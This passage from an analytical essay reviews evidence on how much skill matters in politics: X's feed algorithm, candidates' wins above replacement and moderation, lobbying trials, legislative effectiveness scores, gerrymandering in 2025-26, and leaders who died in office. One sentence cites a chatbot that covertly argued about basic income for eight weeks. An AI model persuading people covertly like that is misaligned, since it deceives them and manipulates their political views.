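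| Negative view of Ukraine's president, in percentage points | 7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility between the parties, in standard deviations | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists. Their posts would still appear in a chronological feed, so switching the algorithm off later would change little. This could also explain the null result at Meta, whose users had used the algorithmic feed for years. However, only about 1,200 participants had chosen a chronological feed, and they may differ from the rest in ways the researchers could not observe.

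The overall effect is more than three times that of the chatbot that covertly argued about basic income for eight weeks. It appeared mainly among Republicans and independents. Partisanship did not change, so the effect may not have changed any votes. The closest evidence on votes comes from a trial that paid people to leave Facebook altogether before the 2020 election. It found a drop in self-reported support for Trump, but the drop did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

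Posts in X's algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological one, so the political tilt may be a by-product of the search for engagement rather than an attempt by anyone at X to persuade users. Earlier research found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. This is strong evidence that owning a feed gives the owner power, but almost no evidence that skill in using it matters.

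The exception is an experiment, cited by Gauthier and colleagues, in which independent researchers used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds. This changed how users felt about the other party, so deliberate choices about ranking can have effects of their own. Comparing several ranking methods, all built to persuade and tested on the same users, would show how steeply the effects rise with skill.

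### Candidates who run ahead of their party

Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero doesn't cover candidates' qualities and positions, so a party might still raise its vote share before the campaign begins by finding better candidates. Analysts measure a candidate's effect with wins above replacement (WAR), a statistic borrowed from baseball. They predict how an ordinary candidate of the same party would do in the district, based on its partisan leaning and conditions such as incumbency and money, then subtract that prediction from the actual result.

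What is left over is part quality and part luck:

WAR = q + u

Here q is what the candidate would add in any election, and u is everything else, such as a weak opponent or an error in the prediction. If q and u are unrelated, and u is unrelated from one election to the next, the correlation between a candidate's scores in two elections is

Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(u))

Suppose q has a standard deviation of three points and u has one of four. The correlation is 9/25, or 0.36, so a candidate who beats the prediction by ten points should expect to beat it by only 3.6 next time. A list of the year's best candidates will therefore include many who were lucky, and a party that copied their methods would copy some that don't help.

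The fiercest argument about WAR is over whether moderation wins votes. Good Authority's *Do moderate candidates really do better in elections?* (2025) explains that "popularists" think candidates win more votes by taking popular positions, because these appeal to swing voters. Split Ticket's *Are Moderates More Electable?* (2025) used eight years of its WAR estimates for Congress to argue that moderates do better, disputing a study by the political scientist Adam Bonica that found moderation hardly matters. In October 2025 the *New York Times* editorial board also argued that moderates have an advantage, of about four percentage points, according to Morris's *The New York Times is wrong about the electoral value of moderation* (2025).

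Bonica replied in *The New York Times’ “Moderation Advantage” Is a Statistical Illusion* that the advantage disappears after controlling for incumbency and fundraising. For example, if incumbents ran three points ahead of other candidates, and 80 per cent of moderates were incumbents compared with 50 per cent of everyone else, moderates would look 0.9 points better even if voters didn't care about moderation.

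But controls can also remove part of a real effect. A representative who won a difficult seat in 2018 because of her moderate positions was an incumbent with plenty of donors by 2024. An analysis that holds incumbency and money constant doesn't count either advantage as an effect of her positions. Critics also objected that the *Times* sorted candidates into just two groups, using endorsements from outside organisations. Writers at the magazine The Argument reran the newspaper's data after these criticisms and still found moderates ahead.

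Close primaries offer a cleaner comparison because which candidate wins is close to random. Andrew Hall studied House primaries between 1980 and 2010 in which a more extreme candidate and a more moderate one nearly tied. When the extreme candidate won, the party's share of the general-election vote was about 9 to 13 percentage points lower than when the moderate won, a much larger effect than any from campaign leaflets.

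Moderates' advantage has probably shrunk since then. Bonica and Jake Grumbach, writing in the Boston Review (2026), accept that moderates used to do better but argue that polarised, nationalised elections have largely ended this. Morris, in *Moderation is not a silver bullet*, finds that the advantage has fallen markedly over 25 years. In his model, moderates still do better on average, but the difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any House race.

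A small positive effect of moderation today fits most of this evidence better than either four points or zero, but a candidate still could not work out what to do from that estimate. In March 2026 Broockman and Kalla released a survey experiment on how much voters respond to candidates' positions on issues, and many advocates of moderation treated it as vindication. Morris (2026) disagrees, pointing out that people who call themselves moderates want very different things, so a plan to "win moderates" does not identify a single position to change.

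So candidates do matter, and choosing a good one could help more than running a better campaign. It is harder to say how much of that depends on intelligence. The advantages of incumbency and money come mostly from a candidate's situation. Finding the right policy positions does take intelligence, but specialists with the same data have disagreed for years over whether moderation helps at all, which suggests that they are limited by how much they can learn from a few hundred noisy races per election. An AI would have the same races to learn from, though it could run far more experiments on individual issues.

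### Lobbyists and lawmakers

Lobbying looks like a better opportunity for a skilled persuader than general-election campaigning. Legislators are a small audience, their job requires them to follow legislation, and many have no firm opinion on obscure bills. Lobbyists offer them policy expertise, which AI has in abundance.

In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer report four field experiments with three lobbyists working on real legislation in two state legislatures. They randomly chose which legislators would be lobbied, and found no significant effect in any of the experiments.

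These results rule out less than the canvassing trials do, because legislatures are small. In a chamber of 150 members, with half lobbied and about half inclined to support the bill anyway, a trial would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if lobbying persuaded at least 23 of every 100 members lobbied. Four such trials pooled together could detect an effect of about 11 in 100. A lobbyist who reliably changed five votes in 100 would be worth a great deal to a client, but the trials would probably miss the effect. The results still count against the view that a good briefing usually wins a legislator over.

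Observational studies have larger samples. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, compared the positions interest groups recorded on bills in Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin with what happened to each bill. But groups choose which bills to lobby on. If they prefer to support bills that are likely to pass, those bills will do well even if lobbying has no effect.

A study by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen comes closer to separating skill from position. They followed Washington lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell by 24 per cent, immediately and for good. The lobbyists' skill and knowledge had not changed, so the lost revenue had depended on the connection. The remaining revenue might reflect skill, but also other connections.

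Legislators themselves differ far more in what they achieve. The political scientists Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman score every member of Congress on how far the bills that member sponsors get. They track five stages: introduction, action in committee, action beyond committee, passage by the chamber, and becoming law. A commemorative bill, such as one naming a post office, counts 1, a substantive bill 5 and a major one 10. If b(i,s) is member i's weighted total at stage s, and the chamber has N members, the score is

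Score = (N/5) × Σ b(i,s)/B(s)

The sum runs over the five stages, and B(s) is the total for all members at stage s, so the average score is 1. Suppose all the laws that began in the House in one two-year Congress have a combined weight of 1,000. A member who sponsors one major law then gets (435/5) × 10/1,000 = 0.87 from the last stage alone, nearly as much as the average member gets from all five stages.

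Many members score close to zero, while committee chairs score several times the average. Members of the majority party and those with long service also score much higher. These differences come mostly from members' positions in the legislature, because a chair decides which bills the committee considers.

Volden and Wiseman therefore also compare each member with a benchmark for people of the same seniority, party status and committee role. Members exceed expectations if their score is more than one and a half times the benchmark, and fall below expectations if it is less than half. Many members fall into each group, and those who do well early in their careers tend to keep doing well, which luck alone would not explain.

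This is among the better evidence for steep returns to skill in politics, though it has gaps. Measuring sponsorship misses the work of building a majority for another member's bill, which was Lyndon Johnson's great talent. Some of the persistence in members' effectiveness may come from a safe seat or an experienced staff. Effective members are also more likely to become chairs, so comparing members with others in the same position may hide some of the reward for ability. Nobody has shown how much of the remaining difference is due to intelligence rather than effort, likeability or a preference for dull bills that can pass.

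### Drawing electoral districts

In most states the legislature draws the districts for the House of Representatives, and the party that controls it can gain seats without gaining votes. It packs the other party's voters into a few districts that they win by huge margins, and spreads its own voters efficiently over the rest.

In a hypothetical state with ten districts of equal size, party A has half the vote. A map-drawer working for A draws some districts where party B has 80 per cent of the vote and divides A's remaining voters evenly among the others. The table shows how many seats A wins if its vote share then falls by the same amount in every district.

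| Districts packed with B's voters | A's share in each other district | A's seats with 50% of the vote | With 45% | With 42% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62.9% | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 57.5% | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 53.3% | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The map drawn to win the most seats is also the most fragile. Americans call a gerrymander that collapses in this way a dummymander. Real maps fail more gradually, because districts differ and incumbents have personal followings.

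A computer program can generate thousands of maps that meet a state's rules on population, compactness and respect for town boundaries, and a party can pick a favourable one. Researchers use the same technique to expose gerrymandering, by comparing the official map with thousands drawn without regard to party. This comparison separates deliberate bias from the effect of where people live.

*Widespread Partisan Gerrymandering Mostly Cancels Nationally, but Reduces Electoral Competition* (Kenny et al., 2022) examines the maps drawn after the 2020 census. Many states had gerrymandered, but the parties' gains largely offset each other, leaving Republicans with a net gain of about two of the 435 House seats. This resembles evenly matched campaigns, where large efforts produce a small net result. The maps also made the House less responsive to swings in the national vote.

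Trump threatened that balance in 2025 by urging Republican states to redraw their maps mid-decade. Texas aimed for five more Republican seats, and California's Democrats responded with a new map of their own. In April 2026 the Supreme Court weakened the Voting Rights Act, and this tilted the national map further towards the Republicans (Rakich, 2026, *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*).

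Republicans lost many of the new districts in November's Democratic wave. *Texas Republicans’ gerrymander backfires as Democrats gain ground in U.S. House delegation* (Hammann and Birenbaum, 2026) reports that Texas Republicans won only one of their five target seats and lost two they already held. *Why Republican redistricting flopped* (Cameron, 2026) counts nine districts that Republicans had redrawn in their own favour but that forecasters rated as toss-ups or leaning Democratic, and Republicans lost all of them.

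A party that loses seats under a new map might have lost them under the old one too. Trende (2026), in *Did Re-Redistricting Actually Hurt Republicans?*, estimated what the old maps would have produced. In each state he compared every district's result with its 2024 presidential vote, took the median swing, and applied it to the old districts. In North Carolina the swing toward Democrats was about 17.4 points of margin, so a district that Trump had carried by 15 would go Democratic by 2.4. The state's new map was meant to elect 11 Republicans and three Democrats. When he wrote, it was heading for ten Democrats and four Republicans, and by his method the old map would have given the same result. In Texas, he thinks Republicans would have lost the two seats under either map.

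Trende calls this a rough heuristic, since different districts might have attracted different candidates, but other analysts reached similar conclusions. Rakich estimates that Republicans won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps. A *New York Times* analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *Redistricting Wars Didn't Really Backfire on Republicans* (2026), found that redistricting backfired on the party only in North Carolina, and only barely. The analysis also suggests that maps drawn without regard to party would have given Democrats nearly 20 more seats in Texas, Florida and Georgia alone. If that is right, gerrymandering no longer comes close to cancelling out between the parties, at least in a year like 2026.

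A map that favours one party can favour the other when voting patterns change. *Quantifying Gerrymandering in Ohio* (2026) compares the state's 2025 map, which favours Republicans under earlier voting patterns, with a large set of computer-generated maps. With the votes cast for governor in 2026, when Democrats took 54.2 per cent, the official map would have given Democrats ten of the 15 seats. A proportional share would be about eight, and most of the generated maps also give them fewer than ten. The result depends on Democrats narrowly passing 50 per cent in one district, and the official map's results were less unusual with the votes from several other 2026 races.

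Most of the gain from gerrymandering comes from having control of the map rather than from skill at drawing it. McCartan, Kenny and colleagues, in *Redistricting Reforms Reduce Gerrymandering by Constraining Partisan Actors*, find that reforms work by limiting what partisans are allowed to do. Even the best map-drawer gains nothing in a state where a commission or a court draws the districts. Software helps those who control the map gain more from it, but both parties have the software, and it may already find maps close to the most favorable the law allows. The harder problem is choosing between more seats with thin margins and fewer seats with safer ones, which means guessing how people will vote in elections up to ten years away.

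### National leaders

A president or dictator can change a country far more than any campaigner can, but their effect is hard to measure. Voters and generals tend to remove leaders when the economy is doing badly, so a recovery under the next leader might have happened anyway.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office, because the timing of a fatal heart attack, for example, does not depend on the economy. According to Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?*, they assembled data on 1,108 leaders of 130 countries from 1945 to 2000. Of these leaders, 65 died in office of natural causes and another 12 died in accidents.

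Nobody can predict whether a dead leader's successor will be better or worse, so the average change in growth says little. Jones and Olken instead asked whether growth changed by more than usual, in either direction. Suppose annual growth has a leader component with standard deviation σL and random shocks with standard deviation σe. If one leader's quality tells nothing about the next one's, the variance of the change in average growth, comparing T years before a death with T years after it, is

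2σL² + 2σe²/T

If leaders make no difference, only the second term of the expression remains. With shocks of five points a year, average growth would typically change by about 3.2 points between the five years before a leader's death and the five years after. If leaders' quality has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the typical change rises to 3.8 points. Because this difference is small, a study of this kind needs dozens of deaths.

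Jones and Olken found that growth changed by more than chance would explain. They estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Over ten years, that would make a country about 16 per cent richer, a far larger consequence than that of any effect in the canvassing or advertising trials.

The effect is concentrated in autocracies, especially those where a leader faces few constraints from parties or a legislature. In democracies it was not statistically significant. Democratic leaders may still make a difference, because few of them died in office and a smaller effect could have gone undetected. The pattern makes sense if courts, coalitions and elections limit how much damage a bad leader can do and how much of their agenda a good one can carry out.

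Unlike the Fox News studies and the trial on X, this design can show that it matters who holds the position, but it does not show why. Jones and Olken had no measure of the leaders' ability, and leaders may differ in ideology, honesty or choice of advisers as much as in intelligence. A new leader can also make things better or worse. Replacing one dictator with another is therefore a high-stakes gamble, and a very able dictator with bad aims could be the worst outcome.

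It is also hard to tell which leaders were good, because luck can affect their growth records as much as quality does. *Leader Value Added*, a World Bank paper that tries to estimate individual leaders' contributions, notes that fast growth helps to justify the rule of leaders such as Deng Xiaoping and Lee Kuan Yew. But with shocks of five points a year, luck gives a leader's ten-year average a standard deviation of 1.6 points, slightly more than the 1.5 due to quality. If a country grows three points faster than expected under one leader for a decade, the best guess is that the leader deserves credit for a little under half of the extra growth.
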